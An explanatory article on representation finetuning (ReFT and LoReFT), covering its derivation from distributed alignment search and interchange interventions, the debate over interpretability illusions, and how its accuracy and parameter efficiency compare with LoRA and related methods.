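# Representation finetuning (ReFT) and its origins in causal intervention research

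## Where did the idea of editing hidden representations come from?

Representation finetuning (ReFT) adapts a language model to a new task by training small edits to the vectors the model computes as it runs, while the model's weights stay frozen. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues introduced it in *ReFT* (2024). They took its main formula, with one substitution, from a technique for finding out what the vectors inside a neural network stand for.

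A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden representation, written h. Its length, d, is 4,096 in a 7-billion-parameter model such as Alpaca. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and the model computes its prediction from the final vectors. Hidden representations change with the input, while the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the same for every input.

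Finetuning normally trains a model's weights further on examples of the new task. Full finetuning changes all the weights, so every task needs its own complete copy of the model. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu and colleagues judged this prohibitively expensive for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Parameter-efficient finetuning (PEFT) methods train only a small number of parameters. The standard PEFT method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is the rank, r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or exceeded the quality of full finetuning on four models. The product can be merged into the original weights after training, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original.

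When ReFT appeared, LoRA and the other leading PEFT methods changed weights. Interpretability research suggested editing hidden representations instead.

### Swapping parts of a computation

Suppose a network performs a task well, and a researcher guesses that it works like a short program with a few named variables. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such a program faithfully describes the network. Matching outputs are not enough, because many different programs give the same outputs. The program and the network should also give the same answer after one changes a variable in the program and makes the corresponding change inside the network.

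The usual way to interfere is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Researchers run the network on a source input and record the values of some neurons, then run it on a base input while setting those neurons to the recorded values. They make the same swap in the program. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the program's.

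Early work of this kind looked for each variable in its own group of neurons, but a network need not be organized that way. Connectionist researchers were already arguing in the 1980s that one neuron can take part in several concepts and that a concept can be spread across many neurons. Geometrically, a concept may occupy a direction, or a subspace of several directions, that is not aligned with the axes of individual neurons.

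Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network small enough to work by hand. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons rotate the input by 20°:

h1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20°

h2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°

The output is h1 + h2 − 1.8, and a positive result means true. The network is right on all four possible inputs. The natural guess is that h1 holds the first input and h2 the second.

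In this example, the base input is [0,1] and the source input is [1,1]. In the AND program, replacing the base's first value with the source's gives "true and true", so the program predicts true. In the network, the hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Replacing the base's first hidden value, h1, with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8, or about −0.26, so the network predicts false. The two predictions differ, so on this evidence the network does not implement the program.

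The second test undoes the rotation before swapping. In the unrotated coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output is about +0.08, which means true. Both tests use the same network, but the first swapped values along the wrong axes.

### Learning where to swap

A swap of this second sort is a distributed interchange intervention (DII). In the notation of the ReFT work, slightly adapted, it is:

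DII(h_base, h_source, R) = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

R is a matrix with r rows and d columns. Its rows are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and they span the subspace being edited. Multiplying h by R gives its r coordinates within that subspace. The bracket is therefore the difference between source and base inside the subspace, and Rᵀ turns it back into a d-dimensional vector. Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value. In the AND network, R is the single row (0.94, 0.34). R h_base is 0 and R h_source is 1, so the formula adds (0.94, 0.34) to (−0.34, 0.94), giving (0.60, 1.28) as before.

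Guerner and colleagues independently developed the same kind of subspace intervention in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023). Wu, Arora and colleagues credit them in a footnote to *ReFT*.

In a real network, nobody knows the rotation angle in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS), the method Geiger and colleagues proposed, learns a rotation R. The researcher picks a layer and a subspace size, draws a base input and a source input, and uses the program to compute what the answer should be after the swap. DAS then performs the swap in the network with the current R, measures how far the network's output is from the program's answer, and adjusts only R by gradient descent, keeping the network and the program frozen.

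The first version trained a complete d × d rotation, which quickly becomes too large. A rotation covering all the tokens in one layer of BERT, a small language model from 2018, would need about 15.4 billion parameters. An appendix to the DAS paper notes that it is enough to learn only the rows for the subspace of interest, so a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional representation needs roughly 512 × 2 parameters. The R in the formula above has this smaller shape, and ReFT depends on it.

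The main experiment used a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to do this perfectly, then tested whether it computes the two equalities separately before comparing them. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, where chance is about 0.50. A brute-force search through groups of adjacent neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the one DAS learned reached 0.73. These scores somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they come from the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to train R. But the gap is large, and DAS scored only at chance when they tested a rival program that stores the identity of the first object.

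A second experiment, on whether one sentence entails another, shows why even a perfect score needs careful interpretation. DAS found a subspace of BERT that behaved exactly like a variable for "this word entails that word". But this subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity (IIA up to 0.98). BERT had stored the two identities separately, and the swap replaced both at once. The corresponding split failed in the equality network, so its subspace did seem to represent the relation itself.

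*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) scaled DAS to Alpaca, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions. It used a version called Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace as well as its direction. Alpaca had to say whether a price falls between two bounds, and it was right 85% of the time. Aligning Alpaca with a program that checks the lower bound gave an IIA of 0.90, and a program that checks both bounds gave 0.86. Two other programs, one based on the distance from the midpoint and one that treats the interval as a single variable, reached only 0.70 and 0.72, against about 0.60 for a random rotation. The lower-bound alignment also carried over to a price range not used in training, where it reached 0.95.

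### What does a successful swap prove?

Because R is trained, it can pick out directions that the network does not use in its ordinary work. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by running DAS on random, untrained networks that scored at chance on the equality task. DAS failed when the hidden layers were small, but IIA rose when they were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They took this as a sign that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. That reading is generous, because a wide enough network evidently does contain directions that change the output in the desired way, even without training.

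The same check on an untrained LLaMA of 7 billion parameters is more reassuring. Wu and colleagues got an IIA of up to 69%, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 66%, and the alignment fell to 0% when they changed the inputs or instructions. The alignments in the trained Alpaca model held under such changes. Testing on new cases therefore seems to matter more than the initial IIA.

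Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised the more specific worry that a swap can succeed along a direction the network never uses, which they call an interpretability illusion. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, so the output is x. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the signal. If one replaces the component along the diagonal between the first two neurons with its value from a source input x′, the hidden values become ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x). The output is then exactly x′, because variation in the disconnected first neuron has activated the dormant second one.

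Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model should name the recipient. DAS found a direction in the hidden neurons of one feed-forward block (an MLP) which, when patched, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the entire block slightly strengthened that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the next weight matrix's output, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. At least three quarters of the dimensions that matrix receives have no effect on its output, so many directions in such blocks could contribute to the illusion.

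DAS worked well in the residual stream, where a single direction reversed the model's answer in 74.8% of cases and kept most of its effect under the same test. Makelov and colleagues regard the residual stream, which is where ReFT makes its edits, as less prone to the problem.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural inputs make representations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction will usually have a component in those directions too. To show this, they use the toy network, where the third neuron carries x. If they remove the part of its direction that the output ignores and swap along the rest, a base of 1 with a source of 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test.

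This counterexample is weaker than it looks because the calculation leaves the remaining direction with a length below 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the formula for a swap along one direction requires, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and gives an output of 5 after all.

Wu and colleagues' complaints about the experiments hold up better. The direction in the GPT-2 block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components jointly produce the answer, so a partial effect from one of them still counts. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, which invites overfitting. Wu and colleagues reran the name task and got much the same numbers, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream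 and 4% in the block. The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about how to describe them. Geiger seems to have ended up on both sides, since a later bibliography lists him as a co-author of the version of the Makelov paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises another problem for causal abstraction. DAS looks for concepts in linear subspaces, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. The paper proves that if any invertible map is allowed in place of a rotation, then under fairly mild assumptions every network that solves a task matches every program for it, so a match no longer shows how the network solves the task. In experiments, flexible non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on the name task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.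 However, the maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from training.

The theorem does not apply to DAS as people normally use it, because that version allows only rotations. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tracked through training, linear maps scored close to perfect only once training was complete, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. But with only rotations allowed, a DAS result depends on the assumption that networks store concepts linearly, which DAS alone cannot establish.

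In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) raise the last objection, that mixing coordinates from two normal representations can produce an abnormal one. If a network's natural representations fill a disc of radius 1, then taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The researchers measured such shifts for three common methods, including Boundless DAS. Some shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others activate pathways that natural inputs never use, or have no visible effect in one context but change the output in another. In the Boundless DAS experiment, the researchers reduced the shift without lowering IIA by adding a training penalty that pulls each swapped representation towards the average of natural ones with the same variable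 values. Potts, a co-author of both DAS and ReFT, also co-authored this paper.

These are objections to DAS as a source of explanations, and someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour can tolerate most of them. An engineer can use a dormant pathway that reliably produces the right answer, even if it is a nuisance for a scientist trying to explain the model. Both should still worry that the model might behave oddly in untested contexts.

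Largely the same group of people developed both DAS and ReFT. Geiger and Wu were joint first authors of DAS. Wu and Arora led the work on ReFT, with Geiger, from his Pr(Ai)²R Group, and Potts also on the team both times. DAS already had most of what a finetuning method needs, namely a frozen network, a small trainable matrix and a loss on the output. ReFT takes the right answers from a task's training data instead of from a hypothesised program, and it learns the values that the source input would have supplied in DAS.

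## How does LoReFT work, and how can so small an edit do so much?

Finetuning has no source input to take new values from, only a prompt and the answer the model should give. LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT), the main method in *ReFT*, therefore computes the new values from the same representation that it edits. It starts from the formula for a distributed interchange intervention (DII),

h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

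and replaces R h_source with a learned function, Wh + b:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is the same kind of matrix as in DII. W has the same shape, but its rows need not be unit vectors or perpendicular to each other, and b is a list of r numbers. Training adjusts only R, W and b.

Multiplying both sides by R gives RΦ(h) = Rh + (Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b, because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. The edit therefore replaces h's coordinates in the subspace, Rh, with Wh + b. The added term has no component at right angles to the subspace, so h doesn't change in those directions.

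As an example, let h be [1, 2, 3], with a one-dimensional subspace R = [0.6, 0.8, 0], W = [0, 0, 1] and b = 0.2. The value of h in the subspace is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the learned function gives 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. The difference is 1, so the formula adds [0.6, 0.8, 0], and h becomes [1.6, 2.8, 3]. Its value in the subspace is now 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 2.8 = 3.2. The value along [0.8, −0.6, 0], which is perpendicular to R, stays at −0.4. The third coordinate also stays at 3, even though the new value depends on it. The edit can therefore depend on all of h, but it changes h only within the subspace.

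This substitution changes the formula's purpose. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses it to test a causal hypothesis, which can turn out wrong. LoReFT tests no hypothesis and trains R, W and b only to lower the loss on a task. DAS also inserts values that the network computed for a real input, whereas Wh + b may be something that no real input would produce. The worry about abnormal representations therefore applies at least as strongly to LoReFT.

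### Functions, positions and layers

ReFT defines an intervention as a function Φ, a set of token positions P and a layer l. After the model computes layer l, the intervention replaces the hidden representation h at each position in P with Φ(h), and the later layers continue from the edited values. A ReFT method is a set of these interventions, no two of which may edit the same position at the same layer.

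The definition also covers some older methods. Activation addition, for example, adds a fixed steering vector at every position of one layer. Another technique removes a direction from h, which is the same as a rank-1 LoReFT with W and b set to zero. According to *ReFT*, the choice of positions separates the family from existing PEFT methods, which apply the same change to every token.

To train LoReFT on a text-generation task, one runs the frozen model on a prompt with the interventions in place. At each step of the correct answer, the model assigns a probability to the next token, given the prompt and the correct tokens so far. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

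−Σᵢ log p_Φ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. Gradients pass back through the frozen layers to R, W and b. For classification tasks, Wu, Arora and colleagues also trained a small classifier on top of the model. Their parameter counts exclude this classifier.

In the LoReFT experiments, the edits applied only to the first few and last few tokens of the prompt, so the computation they required did not grow with the prompt's length. Editing one position was always worse than editing several, but editing too many could slow training.

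Editing both the first and last tokens of the prompt is useful because the two edits can do different things. In a model that generates text from left to right, a token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. If every prompt opens with the same template, the first few representations are always the same, so an edit there amounts to a learned constant. The last tokens come after the whole question, so an edit there can depend on the question.

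*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared edit positions directly, though with steering vectors instead of LoReFT. It scored each vector from 0 to 2 on how well it brought a given concept into the model's answers without making them worse. On Gemma-2-9B, editing the first four prompt tokens scored 0.73, editing the last four scored 0.77, and editing the first two and last two scored 0.92. The advantage of editing both ends was smaller on Qwen2.5-32B (1.16 against 1.08 for the last four) and almost absent on Gemma-2-2B (0.70 against 0.69).

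### How an edit to the prompt reaches the answer

In every layer, the attention mechanism computes a key and a value from each token's representation. Later tokens take in a mix of these values, weighted using the keys. The model stores the prompt's keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. If LoReFT edits a prompt token's representation after layer 10, that token's keys and values change from layer 11 upwards, and the altered cache affects every generated token. An edit to the last prompt token also affects the answer in a second way, because the model predicts the first word from that token's representation, and that word influences the ones that follow. An edit after the final layer can affect the answer only in this second way.

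Bao and colleagues also attribute the effect of prompt-only edits mainly to the cache. When they trained one steering vector for a few prompt tokens and another for all tokens, the two pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.25. This suggests that a prompt-only edit works differently from adding the same vector at every token, but it doesn't show how the prompt-only edit works.

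*ReFT* suggests that LoReFT does worse on arithmetic, where the model writes out its reasoning, partly because the edit wears off as the answer gets longer. In *PreFT*, Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by asking Llama 3.1 8B for texts of specified lengths, up to many thousands of words. They used DiReFT, a simplified LoReFT, on all prompt tokens. The model wrote far too much rather than drifting back to its old behaviour, and most requests for 2,000 words or more ran into the limit of about 32,000 tokens. This did not happen when DiReFT also edited the generated tokens, or when LoRA was active only on the prompt.

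LoRA can change the matrices that compute keys and values, while DiReFT affects the cache only indirectly. This difference does not seem to explain why LoRA did better, because LoRA still worked when the researchers restricted it to the feed-forward layers. Raising DiReFT's rank from 16 to 128 did not help either. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues conjecture that DiReFT injects a fixed signal, which the model cannot turn into a particular target length. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, because what DiReFT adds depends on h.

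### Counting the parameters

R and W each contain r × d numbers and b contains r, so one LoReFT intervention has 2rd + r parameters. For LLaMA-7B, where d is 4,096, an intervention of rank 8 has 65,544 parameters. One intervention at each of the 32 layers brings the total to 2,097,408, or 0.031% of the model. This count assumes that all edited positions in a layer share the same R, W and b, so editing more tokens doesn't add parameters.

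Sharing parameters across positions is optional. *ReFT* formally defines the unshared version as having a separate function for every position, but the reported parameter counts are consistent with two sets per layer, one for the first tokens and one for the last. For example, the set-up for teaching a model to follow instructions used rank 4 at four layers. That takes 131,088 parameters with one set per layer and 262,176 with two, and the second figure matches the reported 262,000. The researchers recommend sharing where possible because it halves the count and sometimes improves results.

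### How much does the DAS formula matter?

DiReFT drops both the orthogonality constraint and the subtraction of the old value:

Φ(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

This is much like LoRA, but it adds a low-rank term to a hidden representation instead of to the output of a weight matrix. It also trains faster than LoReFT. Wu, Arora and colleagues compared it with LoReFT and four other variants on arithmetic word problems. The table gives average accuracy over four datasets and three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

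| Edit | Formula | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | 42.6 (0.46) | 49.6 (0.71) |
| Without the subtraction | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | 42.9 (0.37) | 49.3 (0.39) |
| Without orthogonality | h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h) | 42.4 (0.71) | 49.0 (0.63) |
| DiReFT | h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) | 40.6 (0.44) | 48.0 (1.23) |
| Subspace set to a constant | h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | 37.1 (0.19) | 47.4 (0.64) |
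| Constant added | h + Rᵀb | 31.3 (0.47) | 39.5 (0.81) |

The near-ties at the top are unsurprising, because at a given rank LoReFT, DiReFT and the two variants between them can all make the same edits. Wh − Rh equals (W − R)h, and W can be any matrix, so training can absorb the subtraction into W. Orthogonality does not restrict the edits either, because one can always write W₂ᵀ as Rᵀ times an r × r matrix and fold that matrix into W and b. The formulas differ only in how easily training finds a good edit.

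DiReFT's score of 40.6 does not by itself show that the DAS form trains better, because DiReFT had its own settings while the other variants used LoReFT's. On LLaMA-7B, the search for good settings led to rank 8 at all 32 layers for LoReFT, with parameters shared between the two ends of the prompt. For DiReFT it led to rank 16 at eight layers, with separate parameters for each end. Both set-ups have 2,097,408 parameters.

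When the learned term ignores the input, there is no W to absorb the subtraction, so the subtraction does change what the edit can do. Adding a constant amounts to using a steering vector at the chosen positions. Setting the subspace to a constant instead, as a DII with one fixed source would, scores 5.8 points higher on the smaller model and 7.9 higher on the larger. Full LoReFT, whose new values depend on the input, gains another 5.5 and 2.2 points, though it also has about twice as many parameters. All these results come from arithmetic, the hardest of the tested areas for LoReFT, and may not hold elsewhere.

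Later work also found that the original LoReFT disrupts the model at the start of training. Its W is initially unrelated to R, so the untrained edit overwrites the subspace with arbitrary values, and the model must first recover from the damage. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues instead start with W = R and b = 0, so the edit initially does nothing. They also multiply the edit by a factor proportional to 1/√r. Without this factor, the first training step produces a larger change at higher ranks, so each rank needs its own learning rate.

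Raising the rank did not reliably improve results in the original version, but it did in the new one. The advice in *ReFT* to start with a low rank may therefore partly reflect the poor starting point. Four of the ReFT authors worked on this follow-up, which adopted DiReFT as the form they "found most effective". They got the idea from DAS, but the exact formula they took from it seems to matter little.

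*Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that LoReFT and DiReFT are too rigid because they use the whole subspace for every representation. Its alternative, BaFT, gives each direction in the subspace a weight that depends on h, which makes the edit non-linear. If all the weights equal 1, BaFT reduces to LoReFT.

### How much can one direction hold?

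To test the limits of the method, Wu, Arora and colleagues simplified the edit as far as they could. They removed Wh, so that the edit sets one direction to a fixed value, and applied it at a single layer to the last prompt token. For LLaMA-7B this takes 4,097 parameters, 4,096 for the direction and one for the value. They trained the edit to make the model answer a short, arbitrary prompt with the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. For most choices of layer, the model reproduced up to 2,048 tokens perfectly. It failed badly on longer passages, possibly because of the maximum text length in its pretraining. The 13-billion-parameter model did better on lengths up to 2,560 tokens.

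The edit's 4,097 numbers probably served mostly as a cue for text that the model had already partly learned, rather than storing all 2,048 tokens of the book. The book was very probably in the pretraining data, and English prose is fairly predictable anyway. When the researchers scrambled the order of the words, recovery was much worse, and with random tokens the models recovered only up to 128.

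Pretraining cannot have supplied the random tokens, however. LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each random token carries about 15 bits, and 128 of them carry about 1,900. In a second test, the researchers trained one edit on up to 256 numbered prompts, each with its own random token as the right answer. At layer 20 of the 13-billion-parameter model, recall was nearly perfect, which amounts to roughly 3,800 bits from an edit with 5,121 parameters. Since the edit sets the same value for every prompt, the later layers must combine it with the prompt's number, which the rest of h still carries.

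*ReFT* treats this second result as evidence that the model stores token identities in overlapping directions, which a learned projection can partly separate. But the pairing of numbers with tokens was arbitrary and did not exist before training, so the trained direction cannot have represented it in the original model. More likely, training found a direction that produces the right answers once the later layers have processed it.

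### Why does it work?

Wu, Arora and colleagues, who developed ReFT, write in the blog post *What is representation finetuning?* (2024) that they are "not sure yet" why it works and had not expected it to perform well. Their main guess is that pretraining supplies the abilities and finetuning is closer to style transfer, so putting a few tokens into the right state is enough to start the model on the right kind of answer. Their instruction-following results fit this guess well, since 262,000 parameters and 1,000 examples could hardly teach a model English or general knowledge. The guess explains the random-token tests less well, because there the edit had to supply information that the model lacked.

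They also suggest that the edit works through the computations that follow it, by strengthening or weakening existing causal pathways or by creating new ones. Which of these happens matters a great deal for interpretability, but little to someone who only wants a better model.

*ReFT* calls the method's success a serious challenge to attempts to interpret single neurons in isolation. It argues that because a low-rank edit spread across many neurons can make a base model follow instructions of all kinds, the meaningful units are probably not individual neurons. The blog post goes further and questions whether it is reasonable to describe in words what a single neuron encodes.

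Because the edit is tiny and the weights are frozen, most of the new behaviour must come from mechanisms the model already had, and a distributed direction can evidently activate them. But a direction that triggers a behaviour after training need not have represented anything beforehand. Critics had already objected that DAS could activate dormant pathways, and the objection applies more strongly to LoReFT, because its training rewards any pathway that lowers the loss.

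Successful finetuning is also weak evidence about neurons. RED, an earlier method that *ReFT* uses as a baseline, rescales and shifts each coordinate of h separately, and it also adapts models with very few parameters. Few people would conclude from this that single coordinates are the right units. To support its claim, *ReFT* would need to show that the subspaces LoReFT finds already played the relevant role in the unedited model, for instance by swapping their values between ordinary inputs, as DAS does.

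## How well does ReFT perform for the parameters it trains?

The 2024 experiments in *ReFT* covered commonsense questions, arithmetic word problems, instruction-following and text classification. The largest model had 13 billion parameters. The table compares LoReFT with LoRA, and its last column shows how many parameters LoRA trained for each one that LoReFT trained.

| Test | Model | LoReFT | LoRA | Parameter ratio |
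|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 74.7 | 27 |
| Commonsense | LLaMA-13B | 83.3 | 80.5 | 27 |
| Commonsense | Llama-2 7B | 81.8 | 77.6 | 27 |
| Commonsense | Llama-3 8B | 86.6 | 80.8 | 27 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 46.9 | 27 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 51.1 | 27 |
| Instructions | Llama-2 7B | 85.6 | 81.5 | 32 |
| Instructions, half rank | Llama-2 7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 65 |
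| GLUE | RoBERTa-base | 84.2 | 84.7 | 16 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 88.1 | 16 |

For the commonsense tests, Wu, Arora and colleagues finetuned each model on about 170,000 examples from eight datasets. The model had to pick an answer without writing out any reasoning. LoReFT also beat DoRA, a LoRA variant that trains the lengths and directions of weight vectors separately. DoRA scored 78.1 with LLaMA-7B and 85.2 with Llama-3 8B. About half of LoReFT's lead over DoRA on LLaMA-7B comes from HellaSwag, a dataset in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage. LoReFT scored 93.1 on it and DoRA scored 84.8.

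The instruction-following experiment used Llama-2 7B, finetuned on Ultrafeedback, a set of highly rated chatbot answers. In the Alpaca-Eval test, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The model won 85.6% of these comparisons when trained with LoReFT and 80.9% with full finetuning. It won 81.7% with RED, the coordinate-by-coordinate method, which trained as many parameters as LoReFT. With only 1,000 training examples, the LoReFT model still won 81.9%.

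LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic. Its average score across four datasets was 4.3 points lower on the 7B model and 1.5 points lower on the 13B model. These averages understate the gap because they include AQuA, a dataset with five possible answers per question, on which both methods scored close to the 20% that guessing would give. Without AQuA, the gaps are 6.5 and 3.7 points. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems, the 7B model got 26.0% right with LoReFT and 37.5% with LoRA.

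*ReFT* gives two partial explanations, that the edit's effect fades over long solutions and that the tasks are harder. Later tests did not support the first, which also fits poorly with the instruction-following results, because those answers can be long too. Difficulty may matter more, since one wrong step ruins a calculation but hardly affects a conversational answer.

GLUE is a collection of text classification tasks. The models tested on it were much smaller, with 125 million and 350 million parameters. LoReFT performed about as well as LoRA and RED. Full finetuning did slightly better, scoring 85.6 on the smaller model and 88.6 on the larger one.

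### Were the comparisons fair?

Wu, Arora and colleagues copied most of the baseline scores from earlier papers instead of running the other methods. LoReFT also trained longer, with six passes through the commonsense data and twelve through the arithmetic data, compared with three for the baselines. When the researchers reran LoReFT with three passes and the same number of updates, it scored 79.5 and 83.1 on commonsense with the two LLaMA models, still ahead of DoRA's 78.1 and 81.5. On arithmetic it fell to 39.3 and 48.8, which widened LoRA's lead to 7.6 and 2.3 points.

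*ReFT* criticizes much PEFT research for tuning directly on test sets. The researchers instead chose their settings for LLaMA-7B using 300 examples held back from GSM8K's training data, then reused nearly all of those settings for the commonsense tests and the larger model. They also excluded three arithmetic datasets whose test questions had leaked into the training data. The commonsense result is therefore unlikely to come from overfitting to the test sets.

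They were less strict elsewhere. For instruction-following, they chose settings by Alpaca-Eval score, which was also the final test, although they tuned with a different base model, training set and judge. On GLUE, they replaced some random seeds that gave unstable results, as the RED researchers had done. For one GLUE task on the larger model, they also kept the best of three runs per seed. The differences in GLUE scores are small enough for these choices to matter.

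### What does "15 to 65 times" measure?

In its abstract, *ReFT* describes its interventions as 15 to 65 times more parameter-efficient than LoRA, which is the range of the last column in the table. The 65 comes only from the instruction-following run with half the usual rank. The ratio is also 27 for arithmetic, where LoReFT scored lower than LoRA, so the claim does not mean that LoReFT always matches LoRA's performance with fewer parameters.

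The ratio also depends on the size of the LoRA used for comparison. Halving DoRA's rank lowered its score on LLaMA-7B only from 78.1 to 77.5 and raised it on Llama-2 7B, which suggests that the baselines were larger than necessary. LoRA at rank 1, its lowest setting, trains about 3 million parameters on Llama-3 8B, according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). LoReFT trained about 2.1 million on that model. If rank-1 LoRA had worked as well as the larger one, the ratio would have been about 1.5 instead of 27, but *ReFT* did not test this.

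Lanpouthakoun and colleagues later did something similar, finetuning Llama base models on Tülu-3, a general instruction dataset. They used LoRA and DiReFT, a simplified version of LoReFT, at ranks from 1 to 64. On the 8B model, LoRA averaged 49.6 on their benchmarks at rank 1 and 49.7 at rank 64, so the extra parameters barely improved its average. DiReFT at rank 16, which has roughly as many parameters as rank-1 LoRA, scored 52.7 when it edited every token. On the 1B model, the two methods scored about the same, with 17.5 for DiReFT and 17.7 for LoRA.

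These results show that comparing ReFT with a high-rank LoRA can easily produce an impressive parameter ratio. Rank-1 DiReFT scored 48.9 on the 8B model while editing only the prompt. Both rank-64 and rank-1 LoRA scored within a point of that, though the first trains over 600 times as many parameters as DiReFT and the second only about 10 times as many. DiReFT does seem to use its parameters well, but its advantage is much closer to 10 times than to 600.

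On GLUE, the parameter count also leaves out the classifier on top of the model. For RoBERTa-base, this classifier has about 590,000 trained parameters if it has RoBERTa's standard shape, while the LoReFT edits have about 18,000. Including the classifier for both methods would reduce LoRA's total from 16 times LoReFT's to about 1.5 times.

Some methods that change weights also train very few parameters. VeRA, another LoRA variant, averaged 87.8 on six GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-large while training 0.017% of the model's parameters, and LoReFT averaged 88.0 while training 0.014%. On RoBERTa-base, VeRA did better (85.2 against 83.6) but trained about twice as many parameters. *ReFT* cautions that VeRA's scores come from the training epoch that did best on the same data used for evaluation.

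Morris and colleagues reduced the number of trained parameters much further with TinyLoRA. They decompose each weight matrix into its main directions, which stay fixed. A short trained vector, passed through fixed random matrices, determines how the directions recombine, and many weight matrices can share the same vector. With 13 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Part of this gain may come from learning the expected answer format, since the model scored 88.2% before finetuning in another of their set-ups. In that set-up, the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 parameters and to 55.2 with full finetuning.

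TinyLoRA reached these scores through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate written solutions, as in the 2024 ReFT experiments, it scored only 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters. They estimate that imitation needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance, because the model has to learn every detail of the examples, relevant or not. They did not test ReFT, so their results don't show whether TinyLoRA or ReFT performs better with a given number of parameters. But the results do show that a method can work with very few parameters without editing representations.

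### What do fewer parameters save?

At two bytes per parameter, the LoReFT edits for LLaMA-7B take about 4 megabytes to store, compared with about 110 for the LoRA baseline. The difference matters to someone who stores thousands of finetuned versions, but both are small next to the 13.5-gigabyte model.

The savings in training memory are also modest. If each trained parameter needs 16 bytes for its value, its gradient and the optimiser's two running averages, LoRA needs about 0.9 gigabytes for its trained parameters and LoReFT about 0.03. Both must also hold the full model and many of its intermediate results in memory. Training time does not fall in proportion to the number of trained parameters either, because every example must pass through the whole model and the gradients must pass back through the frozen layers to the earliest edit. *ReFT* reports training a 7B chat model on 1,000 examples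 in 18 minutes on one GPU, but gives no matching time for LoRA.

LoRA adds no inference time once its updates are merged into the model's weights. LoReFT's edits have to stay separate, because they apply only to some tokens and the residual stream has no weights to merge them into. Wu, Arora and colleagues measured the added time on LLaMA-7B with rank-8 edits to the last prompt token at ten layers. Generating 256 tokens took about 0.05 seconds longer than without the edits. Their commonsense set-up edited more tokens and all 32 layers, so it probably adds more time, though most of the extra computation still happens only once, when the model reads the prompt.

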